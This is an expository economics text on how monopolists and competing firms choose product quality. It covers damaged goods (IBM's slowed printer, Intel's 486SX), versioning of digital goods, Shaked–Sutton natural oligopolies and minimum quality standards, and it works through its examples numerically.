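Mussa and Rosen assume that the people who would pay the most for the product would also pay the most to improve it. Srinagesh and Bradburd (1989), in *Quality Distortion by a Discriminating Monopolist*, trace the standard result to this assumption. It fails for the tax software customers discussed earlier, among whom those who most need the product care least about its quality. Suppose a firm prepares their tax returns, at a cost of q²/2 per customer for service of quality q. Businesses value the service at $12 plus $1 for each unit of quality, and households value it at $3 per unit of quality. The quality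 that maximizes value minus cost is 1 for businesses and 3 for households. If the firm sold the household version for the full $9 it is worth to households, a business would gain $6 by buying it, so the firm would have to leave businesses that much surplus on their own version.

In this case the firm can make the household version less tempting to businesses by improving it. Each extra unit of quality lets the firm charge households $3 more but is worth only $1 more to a business. The firm raises the quality from 3 to 5 and charges households $15, and it can then charge businesses $11 for the plain version instead of $7. Its profit from one customer of each kind rises from $11 to $13. As Srinagesh and Bradburd put it, quality "may be enhanced, not degraded" to separate buyers. The firm's best version is now also better than any that competing firms would sell. *Product diversity under monopoly*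 (de Meza, 1997) finds that mildly relaxing Mussa and Rosen's assumption about preferences is enough to make this possible. *Product Varieties in a Quality-Differentiated Goods Monopoly* (Li and Zhang) finds another unfamiliar pattern, in which the lowest quality is too high, the highest is too low, and the range is narrower than is best.

When quality is free, a monopolist that can sell at most one unit to each person would offer only the best quality available, but one that can sell a second unit may choose a lower quality. Gabszewicz and Wauthy (2002), in *Quality underprovision by a monopolist when quality is not costly*, let people buy two units and assume that the second adds less than the first. In their example, a unit of quality u is worth u to the keenest buyer and a second one adds 1 − u/2, so a second unit adds less when the product is better. The firm can choose any quality from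 2/3 to 6/5 at no cost, and it picks about 0.83. It earns 0.343, compared with 0.3 at the best quality, because some people who would have bought two units would buy only one if the quality were higher. If the firm sold only packs of two, it would choose the top quality again. But Gabszewicz and Wauthy point out that buyers could then split the packs and resell the spare units in competition with the firm.

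Mussa and Rosen also assume that buyers know their own tastes. People choosing health insurance or a phone plan often don't, and learning them takes effort. In *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Flexible Learning*, Mensch and Ravid (2022) let the buyer see the menu and then decide how much to learn. They find that the quality of every version, including the top one, is strictly below the efficient level.

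Suppose a buyer's taste is equally likely to be $2 or $3. Learning which would cost him $1.125, and partial information costs less, in proportion to how much of the uncertainty (measured as variance) it removes. The light again costs q²/2 to make. If the seller could be sure the buyer wouldn't investigate, it would treat his taste as $2.50 and sell him a quality of 2.5 for $6.25, its full average value to him. But at that price he would gain by investigating a little, because he could refuse to buy if his taste turned out to be low. To prevent this, the seller has to offer a discount, which with these numbers is q²/18. Because the discount grows with quality, the seller lowers the quality to 2.25 and charges about $5.34. The quality is too low even though the buyer knows no more than the seller and there is only one version on offer.

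The result depends on the cost of learning. Mensch and Ravid assumed that the marginal cost of learning, meaning the cost of moving the buyer's estimate of his taste a little further, rises without limit as the estimate nears either extreme. Mensch, Ravid and Thereze drop this assumption in *Monopoly, Quality, and Costly Information* (2022), whose August 2026 revision supersedes Mensch and Ravid's paper. They find that the top version is efficient only if the buyer may end up certain that he has the highest possible taste. When learning costs are low enough, and there is a limited number of possible tastes that satisfy a regularity condition, buyers learn everything and the top version is efficient again. A low learning cost can even leave a buyer better off than free learning. If he has only two possible tastes, the seller has to compensate him, through lower prices, for the cost of learning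 which one he has, and the compensation exceeds that cost.

When learning costs are steep, the seller also needs at most two versions, however many tastes there are, because getting buyers to distinguish finely between their possible tastes would cost more than it brings in. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist, facing a continuous spread of tastes, would sell a continuous range of qualities, which few real product lines resemble.

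## What changes when a product is developed once and copied?

Fay's cheap bicycle light was poor partly because a worse light costs less to make. A software company that can copy its best program for almost nothing has no such reason to sell a worse one, but companies sell worse versions anyway. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) observed in *Damaged Goods* that manufacturers sometimes degrade part of their finished output into a lower-quality version, called a damaged good, so that they can charge different buyers different prices. They also observed that this may leave nobody worse off.

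One of their cases is a laser printer, which the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes for a general audience. In 1990 IBM introduced a much cheaper version that was 50 percent slower. *PC Magazine* found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that IBM had added to slow the cheaper one down. The slower printer therefore probably cost more to make.

Tredennick (1991) reported that Intel was making three products from essentially the same 486 chip. The full version, the 486DX, cost $588. The 486SX, in which Intel had disabled the unit that does floating-point arithmetic, cost $258. The 487SX, an upgrade for 486SX owners, was a full-function chip and cost $799. Someone who bought the 486SX and later upgraded paid $1,057 for what other customers got for $588.

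Some people claim that Intel made the early 486SX from chips whose floating-point unit had failed, which would mean Intel was salvaging rejects rather than damaging good chips. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* gives a reason to doubt this. The 486DX was shipping in volume by late 1989 and the 486SX appeared only in mid-1991, so Intel had no cheap version to sell when defects would have been most common. The more plausible but officially unconfirmed account comes from someone who claims to have worked on the 486 and says that Intel could permanently switch off the unit after production.

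Damage to a service is even harder to prove. Consultants told McAfee that FedEx held back second-day packages so that customers would not rely on them arriving early. In March 2006 he mailed pairs of packages, one next-day and one second-day, from Pasadena to four destinations. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007) reports that three of the second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled as fast as the others. He concluded that FedEx may lower the quality of the slower service, but not systematically.

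### How everyone can gain

Suppose a program has two potential buyers and copies cost nothing to make. Hal values the full program at $10 and a damaged version at $5. Ida values them at $4 and $3.50. If the firm sells only the full program, it charges $10 and sells to Hal alone, because selling to both at $4 would bring in only $8.

If the firm also sells the damaged version, it can charge Ida $3.50. Hal would gain $1.50 by buying that version, so the firm has to charge him $8.50 for the full program to give him the same gain. It now earns $12 instead of $10, Hal is $1.50 better off, and Ida is no worse off. With prices of $8.40 and $3.40, all three gain. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement.

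Hal gains because Ida was not a customer before. If there were a second buyer like Ida, a firm with only the full program would charge $4 and sell three copies, earning $12. By also selling the damaged version, it earns $15.50, but Hal pays $8.50 instead of $4 and both Idas get a worse program. The total value buyers get from the programs falls from $18 to $17. Damaging a product therefore helps buyers when it brings in people the firm would not otherwise serve, and can harm them when the firm would have sold everyone the full product.

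### When damaging a product pays

The scheme worked because the damage cut the program's value by half for Hal but only by an eighth for Ida. Suppose instead that the damaged version is worth the same share, s, of the full program's value to both. The firm can charge Ida 4s for it. Hal would gain 6s by buying it at that price, so he will pay at most 10 − 6s for the full program. Together they pay 10 − 2s, which for any s above zero is less than the $10 the firm earns by selling only to Hal.

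McAfee turned this into a general condition. Let v be a buyer's value for the full product, λ(v) the same buyer's value for the damaged one, and c the cost of a copy of either. The condition concerns the ratio

(λ(v) − c)/(v − c).

A monopolist earns more by selling both versions if this ratio falls as v rises at the price it would charge for the full product alone. If the ratio never falls, the monopolist should sell only the full product. This result assumes that values vary continuously across buyers. With only two buyers, the ratio also has to fall far enough, so a damaged version worth $8 to Hal and $3.50 to Ida would not raise profit.

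The condition does not depend on how many buyers have each value, except through the monopoly price. Suppose the firm starts at that price, p, and introduces a damaged version to reach buyers who value the full product at up to a dollar less. It earns about λ(p) − c from each new buyer. To attract them, it has to price the damaged version about λ′(p) below λ(p), where λ′ is the rate at which λ rises with v, and give each existing buyer the same discount on the full product so that they don't switch. At p, there are p − c existing buyers for every new buyer the firm would gain by lowering its price by a dollar, so the damaged version is profitable if λ(p) − c is greater than λ′(p)(p − c).

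In Mussa and Rosen's model, each buyer's willingness to pay is proportional to quality, so the monopolist would not profit from damaging a finished light. It sells low-quality versions only because they cost less to make.

Damaging a product is also unprofitable if it lowers the product's value by the same number of dollars for every buyer. The ideal damaged product is worth as much as the full one to the less keen buyers, and the keenest buyers value it no more than the less keen ones do. If the damaged program were worth $4 to both Hal and Ida, the firm could charge $10 for the full program and $4 for the damaged one, and collect the most each buyer would pay. McAfee thinks the old airline rule that discount passengers must stay over a Saturday night came close to this ideal, because it hardly bothered holidaymakers but kept business travellers away from home for the weekend.

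### What a monopolist develops and whom it gives the best version

Deneckere and McAfee take the two qualities as given and ask what a firm does with them. Dall'Ara and Sartori also let the firm choose the quality of its best version, at a development cost. As in the word processor example, their planner gives everyone that version and sets its quality based on the average valuation.

In the model, a buyer values a product of quality q at g(q) + θq. The first part, g(q), is the same for everyone, and each further improvement in quality adds less to it. The second part depends on θ, the buyer's taste for quality. Sartori (2018), in *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods*, an earlier version of the work, interprets the two parts as basic and professional uses. For example, everybody needs a statistics program to compute an average, but only some people need it to handle very large datasets.

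The common part makes it worthwhile to sell more than one version, because a basic version then keeps a larger share of the full program's value for people who care little about quality than for professionals. Without the common part, value is θq, every buyer values a worse version at the same share of the best one, and McAfee's condition fails. The monopolist then sells a single version, as in the earlier market where it served half the population with a quality of 0.25.

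Suppose tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, g(q) is √q, and developing a best version of quality q costs q²/2. A small improvement in quality is worth 1/(2√q) + θ per unit to a buyer with taste θ, and 1/(2√q) + 0.5 on average. This average equals the marginal development cost, q, at q = 1, which is the efficient quality for everyone.

The monopolist first has to decide how much to degrade. Supplying a better version to buyers with a low taste costs it nothing, so the screening rule from the previous section becomes

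1/(2√q) + θ − (1 − θ) = 0.

This gives a quality of 0.25 for the buyer with a taste of 0 and about 0.39 for a buyer with a taste of 0.1. Quality rises with taste along this curve until it reaches the best version the firm has developed, and everyone with a higher taste gets that version. Dall'Ara and Sartori call the buyer at the point where quality stops rising the marginally bunched buyer.

This buyer also determines how good the best version is. If the firm improves it slightly, the lower versions and their prices stay the same. Only the people who buy the best version get the improvement, and the firm can charge them no more for it than the marginally bunched buyer would pay. If b is that buyer's taste, the firm stops improving when

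(1 − b) × (1/(2√q) + b) = q.

Combined with the screening rule, this gives q ≈ 0.65 and b ≈ 0.19. The 81 percent of the population with the highest valuations buy the best version, and the lowest-valuation buyer among them values a unit of improvement at 0.81. Marginal revenue is therefore 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.65, which equals marginal cost. The other 19 percent buy degraded versions. The worst version has a quality of 0.25 and sells for 0.50, while the best sells for about 0.86.

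The firm's best version is worse than the planner's, and some people don't get even that version. Welfare is 0.88, compared with 1 under the planner. It would be 0.92 if the firm gave its best version to everyone, so about two-thirds of the loss comes from developing too little quality and one-third from degrading the product for some people.

The two problems affect different buyers, so fixing one can leave the buyers affected by the other no better off. If a government subsidized development until the monopolist's best version reached the efficient quality of 1, the bottom 19 percent of buyers would still receive the same degraded versions, and the share of buyers with degraded versions would rise to 25 percent. Market growth has a similar effect. If the population doubled, the quality of the best version would rise from 0.65 to about 1.09, but the worst would stay at 0.25.

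### Banning versions

A regulator might respond by requiring the firm to sell one quality to everyone. Dall'Ara and Sartori prove that if the monopolist was degrading its product, this requirement makes the best version worse. A firm with only one version also sells it to people who value quality less than the best version's previous buyers did, and the price of an improvement then depends on what these people would pay for it.

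In the worked case, the firm sells to everyone, including the buyer with a taste of 0, and develops a quality of 0.63 instead of 0.65. The people who had degraded versions gain far more quality than the others lose, and the others are better off too because the price falls from 0.86 to 0.79. Every buyer gains except the one with a taste of 0, who has no surplus either way. The firm's profit falls by about 1 percent, and welfare rises from 0.88 to 0.91.

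The ban works less well if it leads the firm to stop serving its least keen customers. Suppose the common part of the value is half as large, √q/2. Under the ban, the quality of the best version falls from about 0.47 to 0.44, and the 12 percent of people with the lowest taste for quality, who would otherwise have bought a degraded version, get nothing. Total welfare hardly changes. The ban would do more harm in Ida's case, because she would go without the program and Hal would pay $10 again.

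These results assume that the regulator can tell a degraded version from a different product, and that buyers agree on how the versions rank in quality. The second assumption may not hold for AI models sold with different safeguards.

### Competition to develop the best version

Dall'Ara and Sartori also let several firms compete. Each firm first chooses how good a version to develop and pays for it. The firms then see what their rivals have developed and set prices for every quality up to their own best. If one firm has developed a quality of 0.6 and another 0.4, both can supply 0.4 at no further cost, so competition drives the price of that quality, and of everything below it, to zero. The leader can charge only for the improvement from 0.4 to 0.6. The follower earns nothing and loses what it spent on development.

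Since no firm wants to come second, one possible outcome is that a single firm develops the quality a monopolist would and the rest stay out. In the only other equilibria, two or more firms choose their qualities at random and earn zero profit on average. The best version is then always worse than the monopolist's, because no firm would develop a higher quality than the monopolist and each might develop a lower one. But more buyers get the best version, and the free version is sometimes better than the worst one a monopolist would sell.

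With two firms in the worked case, each picks a quality between 0 and 0.65, and half the time it picks 0.40 or less.

| Market | Best version | Worst version | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 1 | depends on price | depends on price | 1 |
| Monopolist with versions | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Monopolist under a ban | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
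| Two active firms (averages) | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Buyers are much better off with two firms than with one, but welfare is lower, because both firms pay for development and the market uses mainly the better result. Welfare falls further with each additional active firm. Whether monopoly or duopoly does better depends on the cost of development. If the monopolist would not degrade its product, competition only adds waste. If development is close to a fixed cost, so that a good version costs hardly more than a poor one, duopoly does better because it gets a good version to nearly everyone.

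Free basic versions are common in software, as the model predicts. The free Open Office appeared in 2002, twelve years after Microsoft sold its first Office package, and Sartori notes that increased competition may be the reason. He acknowledges that firms may also give products away to win loyal customers or to sell advertising, so free versions alone are weak evidence of this kind of competition.

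The prediction also depends on the order of events and on what firms can commit to. In this model, a firm that develops a high-quality product cannot commit to staying out of the market for lower-quality ones. If it could, its rival would have a segment to itself and could charge for a worse product.

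## How do two competing firms choose their qualities?

In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model of competing developers, the firm that comes second earns nothing because the leader can also sell every quality below its own best one. The older theory of quality competition limits each firm to one version, so the firms end up serving different buyers and the second firm can make a profit.

Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *Price competition, quality and income disparities*, studied two firms that have no costs and sell to people with the same tastes but different incomes. They worked out how prices depend on those incomes and on the two firms' qualities. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, let the firms choose their qualities. In their model, firms first decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter choose a quality, then set prices after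 seeing their rivals' qualities. Quality comes before price because a firm can change its price at will but must modify its production facilities to change its product. Economists solve such a game backwards, by working out the prices that would follow from each pair of qualities and then asking which qualities firms would choose if they foresaw those prices.

### Prices when the qualities are given

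If two firms sell the same quality and copies cost nothing, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. They undercut each other until the price reaches zero, so neither recovers any of its development costs. Either firm can avoid this by choosing a different quality from its rival's.

Suppose tastes for quality are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and copies cost nothing to make. One firm sells quality q₁ at price p₁, and the other sells a better quality, q₂, at price p₂. A buyer undecided between the two products has a taste of (p₂ − p₁)/(q₂ − q₁), the extra price divided by the extra quality. A buyer undecided between the worse product and nothing has a taste of p₁/q₁. The high-quality firm sells to everyone whose taste is above the first of these values, and the low-quality firm sells to everyone whose taste is between the two.

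Given its rival's price, the high-quality firm earns most by charging p₂ = (p₁ + q₂ − q₁)/2, and the low-quality firm by charging p₁ = p₂q₁/(2q₂). Both conditions hold at only one pair of prices:

p₂ = 2q₂(q₂ − q₁)/(4q₂ − q₁) and p₁ = q₁(q₂ − q₁)/(4q₂ − q₁).

The high-quality firm then sells to a share 2q₂/(4q₂ − q₁) of the population, and the low-quality firm to half as many people. Multiplying prices by sales gives revenues of

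4q₂²(q₂ − q₁)/(4q₂ − q₁)² for the better product and q₁q₂(q₂ − q₁)/(4q₂ − q₁)² for the worse one.

Both prices contain the factor q₂ − q₁, so they fall to zero as the qualities converge. Shaked and Sutton proved in a similar model that both firms' revenues rise when the better product improves. The low-quality firm gains from its rival's improvement because the products become less alike and the rival has less reason to cut its price.

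### When better quality is free

Suppose any quality up to 1 costs nothing to develop. The high-quality firm chooses 1, since its revenue always rises with its own quality. The low-quality firm could also choose 1. The table shows what the prices and revenues would be for some of its options.

| Low-quality firm's choice | Its price | Rival's price | Its revenue | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
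| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.020 | 0.163 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.071 | 0.250 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| 0.75 | 0.058 | 0.154 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 0.90 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low-quality firm's revenue is greatest at a quality of 4/7, where it earns 1/48 and its rival earns 7/48. Boccard and Wauthy (2010), in *Equilibrium Vertical Differentiation in a Bertrand model with Capacity Precommitment*, show that this is the only equilibrium, apart from which firm takes which role. The low-quality firm could improve its product at no cost, but doesn't because a better product would lead its rival to cut its price. Together the firms earn a third less than the 0.25 that a monopolist with the best product would earn, and they serve seven-eighths of the population, compared with half under the monopolist.

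The figure of 4/7 depends on some people buying from neither firm. A better cheap product attracts some of them, which is why the low-quality firm doesn't choose an even lower quality. *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (Alvisi, 2000) reports that Wauthy showed in 1996 that the spread of tastes determines whether such people exist. If tastes run from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, and the rival sells quality 1, everybody buys as long as the cheap product has a quality of at least 0.25. Above that level, an improvement only makes the products more alike and lowers both prices. The low-quality firm therefore stops at 0.25 and charges 0.125, the most its least interested customer will pay. It sells to a sixth of the population, and the other firm sells to the rest at 0.625. The quality gap between competing firms can therefore be wider when everybody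 buys than when some people might not.

### When quality costs money to develop

Tastes again range from 0 to 1, and each firm pays a development cost of q²/2 for a product of quality q. A monopolist would choose a quality of 0.25, as calculated earlier. Two competing firms, anticipating the price competition that follows, each raise quality until a further improvement would add as much to development cost as to revenue. They choose qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048.

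| Market | Better product | Worse product | Share served | Total profit | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 0.25 at a price of 0.125 | none | 50% | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Two firms | 0.253 at a price of 0.108 | 0.048 at a price of 0.010 | 79% | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| Planner | 0.5 | none | 100% | depends on price | depends on price | 0.125 |

Competition improves the best product by only about 1 percent. Its main effects are to lower that product's price by 14 percent and to bring in people who would otherwise buy nothing. Everyone who would have bought from the monopolist now gets a slightly better product for less. Most of the new customers buy the other firm's product, which has less than a fifth of the quality, so the average quality of what people buy falls from 0.25 to about 0.185. No buyer is worse off.

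Adding a second firm closes about a tenth of the welfare gap between the monopolist's market and the planner's. Most of the gap remains because the best product is still only half as good as the planner's, and the second firm's product is worse.

Barigozzi and Ma (2018), in *Product differentiation with multiple qualities*, use two effects to explain how firms choose their qualities. The first, which they call the Spence effect, leads each firm towards the quality that suits its marginal buyers. In their model everybody buys from one of the two firms, so the firms have the same marginal buyers, and this effect alone would lead them to the same quality. The second, the price-reaction effect, is the influence of a firm's quality on the price its rival later charges.

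In the market above, the low-quality firm has two groups of marginal buyers: those undecided between the two products and those undecided between the worse product and nothing. If its rival's price stayed at 0.108, a small improvement would add revenue at a rate of 0.069 per unit of quality. But the rival would respond by cutting its price, which reduces that rate by 0.021. The remaining 0.048 equals the marginal development cost at a quality of 0.048, so the firm stops there. For the high-quality firm, the marginal buyers add revenue at a rate of 0.249, and the price reaction adds another 0.004 because moving further from its rival lets the rival charge more. The price reaction therefore explains much of the worse product's low quality but hardly any of the better product's quality.

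### Which firm earns more

After paying for development, the high-quality firm earns 0.024 and the low-quality firm earns 0.0015. The low-quality firm still does better than it would by staying out, which would earn it nothing, or by matching its rival's quality, which would bring in no revenue and lose it the development cost. If it instead developed a higher quality than its rival's 0.253, it would lose at least 0.025, because it would have to pay for an expensive product and then sell it against a close substitute. Either firm could end up with the better product, and Shaked and Sutton say that their kind of model doesn't determine which.

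When copies cost nothing to make, the better product brings in more revenue. The high-quality firm can always match its rival's price, and it would then sell to all of the rival's customers as well as its own. If it chooses another price, that price must earn at least as much. This argument covers revenue but not development costs. *Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly* (Lehmann-Grube, 1997) shows that the high-quality firm also earns the higher profit for every convex development cost, meaning one that rises ever faster with quality, whether the firms choose their qualities at the same time or one after the other.

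But if a better product costs more per copy, the high-quality firm may be unable to match its rival's price without losing money. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, also assumes that buyers get a baseline benefit from the product regardless of its quality. If quality means safety, for example, the baseline is everything else the product does for them. He finds that the low-quality firm leads in both sales and profit if it has a cost advantage and buyers care little enough about quality compared with the baseline.

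Suppose a buyer with taste θ gets a benefit of 0.4 + θq from a product of quality q, where tastes range from 0 to 1. Qualities can lie between 0.5 and 1, and each copy costs 0.9 times its quality to make. One firm chooses a quality of 1 and charges 0.99, and the other chooses 0.5 and charges 0.57. The high-quality firm sells to 17 percent of the population and earns 0.015. The low-quality firm sells to 49 percent and earns 0.059, about four times as much. The high-quality firm would lose money if it matched the price of 0.57 to win those customers, because each copy costs it 0.90.

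This fits many consumer markets better than the model with free copies, in which the better product always sells twice as many units as the worse one. Kuhn cites organic food, which had about 2 percent of the German market in 2000, and low-solvent paints, which had about 23 percent of the West German market in 1993. These shares don't establish which firm is more profitable, because his model also allows an intermediate case in which the low-quality firm sells more but the high-quality firm makes the larger profit. *Quality-Based Competition, Profitability, and Variable Costs* reports that seemingly slight changes in how unit cost curves upward with quality can change which firm is more profitable and how far apart the products are in quality.

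### Why only a few firms may survive

With horizontally differentiated products, a larger market has room for more firms, because a newcomer can always place its product between two existing ones and serve the customers whose tastes are closest to it. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed that when products differ in quality, the number of firms may be limited, however large the market and however small the fixed cost of entry. They called such a market a natural oligopoly.

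The limit comes from price competition among the best products. Let tastes be spread evenly from a to b, let copies cost nothing to make, and let t be the lowest taste among the top firm's customers. Then t is the price difference between the top firm and the next one, divided by their quality difference. If the top firm raises its price slightly, it earns more in proportion to its sales, b − t, but loses the customers who were almost indifferent between the two products. At the most profitable price, the gain equals the loss, so b − t equals the top firm's price divided by the quality difference. This is at least as large as t, because the top firm's full price is at least as large as the price difference. So t is at most b/2, and the top firm serves at least everyone whose taste is between b/2 and b.

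The same reasoning applies to the next firm, which loses customers on both sides when it raises its price. Its lowest customer has a taste of at most t/2, and therefore at most b/4. If b is less than 4a, nobody has a taste that low, so the two best products cover the whole market and a third firm with a worse product would sell nothing even at a price of zero. When tastes run from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, the third firm could only sell to people with tastes below 0.375, and there are none. A wider range of tastes leaves room for more firms, but b has to double for each additional firm the argument allows.

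Shaked and Sutton used this result to find how many firms would enter when the range of tastes leaves room for two. (People in their model differ in income, which has the same effect.) If three firms entered, the one with the lowest quality would earn nothing, so each would raise its quality to avoid that position. All three would end up offering the highest quality possible and charging nothing for it. A third firm would foresee this and stay out if entry cost anything at all. Shaked and Sutton could not extend the proof to markets with room for more than two firms, and left open whether the surviving firms there would choose distinct qualities.

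Whether the number of firms is limited depends on the unit cost of quality. The 1983 paper's condition for a limit is that all buyers would rank the products in the same order if each sold at its unit cost. Software meets this condition because everyone who cares about quality would choose the best program at a price of zero. Helmets do not meet it, because Ann, Carl and Eve would each choose a different quality if helmets sold at cost. A new firm can always offer a helmet between two existing ones that suits some buyers better than either, so any number of firms can coexist, as in a market for horizontally differentiated goods.

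Shaked and Sutton therefore expected natural oligopolies in industries where improving quality mainly takes research and development or other fixed costs. A better product in these industries may cost little more to make, or even less if the firm also improves its manufacturing. They note that many firms could still sell an identical basic product at unit cost, alongside a few firms with better ones. But if entering the market has any fixed cost, the basic sellers disappear because they can't recover it. Improving an AI model raises both development costs and unit costs, so the theory doesn't determine how many developers could survive.

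The condition also has an exception, which applies to the market in which firms chose qualities of 0.253 and 0.048. Tastes there run down to 0, and someone with a taste of 0 is indifferent between all free products, so a new firm can always enter with a lower quality than the others. If the first two firms kept their qualities, a third firm with a quality of 0.009 would make a profit of about 0.00005, compared with the second firm's 0.0015. In theory the number of firms is unlimited, but a very small entry cost would keep the third one out.

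A larger market raises quality. If the population doubled, both firms' qualities would double, to about 0.507 and 0.096, and the same share of people would buy from each. Their profits before any entry cost would be four times as large. If even the lowest taste for quality is well above zero, these larger profits would not attract another firm once the market has reached its limit on the number of firms, because a newcomer with a third quality would find no buyers.

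### Competing in quantities

Firms that compete by setting prices choose different qualities because equal products lead to a price war. In some industries, firms instead decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. If two such firms both sell quality 1 in the market with free quality and tastes from 0 to 1, each supplies a third of the population at a price of 1/3 and earns 1/9. A firm with quality q facing a rival with quality 1 earns q/(4 − q)², which rises until q reaches 1, so it matches its rival's quality instead of stopping at 4/7, as it would if the firms set prices.

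Boccard and Wauthy obtain a similar result even when firms set prices, provided that they first commit to a production capacity. A firm that cannot serve extra customers gains nothing by undercutting its rival, so limited capacity keeps prices up without the firms needing to offer different qualities. When quality costs little, both firms sell the same quality in equilibrium. Once the products are identical, many outcomes are possible in their model, including one in which each firm sells half of what a monopolist would, at the monopolist's price. The result depends on the assumption that firms never turn away a customer who wants to buy at the posted price, which is less common in models of limited capacity.

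If quality is expensive, firms differentiate even when they compete in quantities. In *Endogenous Quality Choice*, Motta (1993) compared price and quantity competition when quality raises either fixed development costs or unit costs. Firms chose different qualities in every case, and the gap was wider under price competition. With a development cost of q²/2, for example, firms choose qualities of about 0.253 and 0.048 when they compete in prices, and 0.252 and 0.090 when they compete in quantities. Under quantity competition, the cheaper product is nearly twice as good, but both products are more expensive and only 73 percent of people buy one. Welfare is 0.062, slightly less than under the monopolist. Motta also found that price competition is better for welfare when quality has a fixed cost. It makes the worse product worse, but buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose in quality.

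### Several versions and several qualities

The assumption that each firm sells only one version matters most when copies cost nothing to make. If the firms with qualities of 1 and 4/7 could also sell degraded versions of their products, the market would work as in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model. The price of the 4/7 version would fall to zero, and the high-quality firm's revenue would fall from 0.146 to 0.107.

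When better products cost more per copy, firms can each sell several versions and still keep some of their profit. *Multiproduct Duopoly with Vertical Differentiation* finds that if the unit cost rises with the square of quality, each firm has a reason to offer a range of qualities. Competition is then stronger than if each firm sold one version, with lower profits and higher buyers' surplus and welfare. This weakens the prediction that each firm settles on a single quality far from its rival's. The limit on the number of firms is more robust, since Shaked and Sutton say it also holds for firms with several products.

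Rivals can also choose the same top quality when customers find it costly to change supplier. *Two at the Top* considers firms that compete repeatedly on price for such customers. When switching costs differ enough between customers, two firms offer the best quality and together have more than half of the market. Firms with lower quality survive only by poaching customers from others.

Most products also have more than one quality. Barigozzi and Ma give the example of BMW, whose cars people generally consider better performers but less comfortable than those of Lexus. Both makes are better than Yugo's cheap cars in both respects. Earlier models had often concluded that firms would differ in one quality and match each other in the rest. Barigozzi and Ma trace this result to two convenient assumptions, that tastes are evenly spread and that the cost of one quality does not depend on the level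 of another. If either assumption fails, firms are likely to differ in the other qualities as well.

Their results describe what an equilibrium must look like if one exists, but do not prove that one always does. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on the order of decisions. If two firms chose quality and price at the same time, neither could use its quality to influence the other's price. Only the Spence effect would remain, so both would choose the quality that suits their shared marginal buyers and sell it at cost.

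## What does a minimum quality standard do?

Two firms that fear a price war make products of different quality, so the cheaper product can be poor even when its maker could improve it at little cost. A regulator can respond with a minimum quality standard, which sets the lowest quality that firms may legally sell. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) showed that such a standard can raise quality even at a firm that already exceeds it, and can lower the price per unit of quality throughout the market.

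### How a floor can help every buyer

The firms in Ronnen's model pay a development cost for quality and compete on price, like the two firms that chose qualities of 0.253 and 0.048. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum quality of 0.06 in that market.

The low-quality firm raises its quality only to 0.06, because it would have preferred to stay lower. This makes the two products closer substitutes, so if the high-quality firm kept its quality the same, competition would push its price down from 0.108 to 0.103.

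The top firm can win back some of that by improving its product. Before the floor, a further improvement added revenue at a rate of 0.253 per unit of quality, equal to the marginal development cost. With a closer rival, the rate rises to 0.255 because moving away from the rival is worth more. The top firm therefore raises its quality to about 0.255 and charges 0.104. Each further improvement costs more than the last, so the firm doesn't fully restore the old gap, which shrinks from 0.205 to 0.195.

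As a result, the price per unit of quality, which economists call the hedonic price, falls from 0.425 to 0.406 for the better product and from 0.213 to 0.203 for the worse one. Every buyer gains, including the people who bought nothing before and now buy the cheaper product, and those who switch from the cheaper product to the better one.

| Floor | Better product | Worse product | Share who buy | Top firm's profit | Other firm's profit | Buyers' surplus | Welfare |
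|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 at 0.108 | 0.048 at 0.010 | 78.7% | 0.024 | 0.0015 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| 0.06 | 0.255 at 0.104 | 0.06 at 0.012 | 79.7% | 0.023 | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| 0.09 | 0.262 at 0.094 | 0.09 at 0.016 | 82.0% | 0.017 | 0.0004 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 at 0.125 | none | 50% | 0.031 | none | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The top firm pays for most of this. Ronnen also proved that the low-quality firm gains from a mild floor, according to *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003). The floor commits the firm to a quality it could not credibly have promised, and its rival responds by raising its own quality. In this market the gain is negligible and exists only for floors less than 1 percent above 0.048. A floor of 0.06 reduces the low-quality firm's profit.

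The last row of the table shows that too high a floor can leave buyers worse off than no floor at all. Above a floor of about 0.096, the low-quality firm can't recover its development cost and leaves. The top firm becomes a monopolist, lowers its quality to 0.25 and raises its price. It would therefore oppose a floor of 0.09 but welcome one of 0.10. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) finds that a standard can make predation possible, and Garella cites work on how leading firms might manipulate a regulator's choice of standard.

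Ronnen argues that the case for a minimum standard is stronger when good products also benefit people other than the buyer, as safety products do. That holds if each extra unit of a good product brings such a benefit, but it is less clear if each unit does some harm. Garella describes a model by Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero in which an emissions standard makes each product cleaner but also sharpens price competition, which may raise sales enough to increase total pollution.

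### Assumptions that reverse the result

Buyers gain in Ronnen's model because the floor narrows the quality gap between firms, which lowers prices. Later authors changed his assumptions one at a time, and several found that the gap can widen, prices can rise or the top firm's quality can fall.

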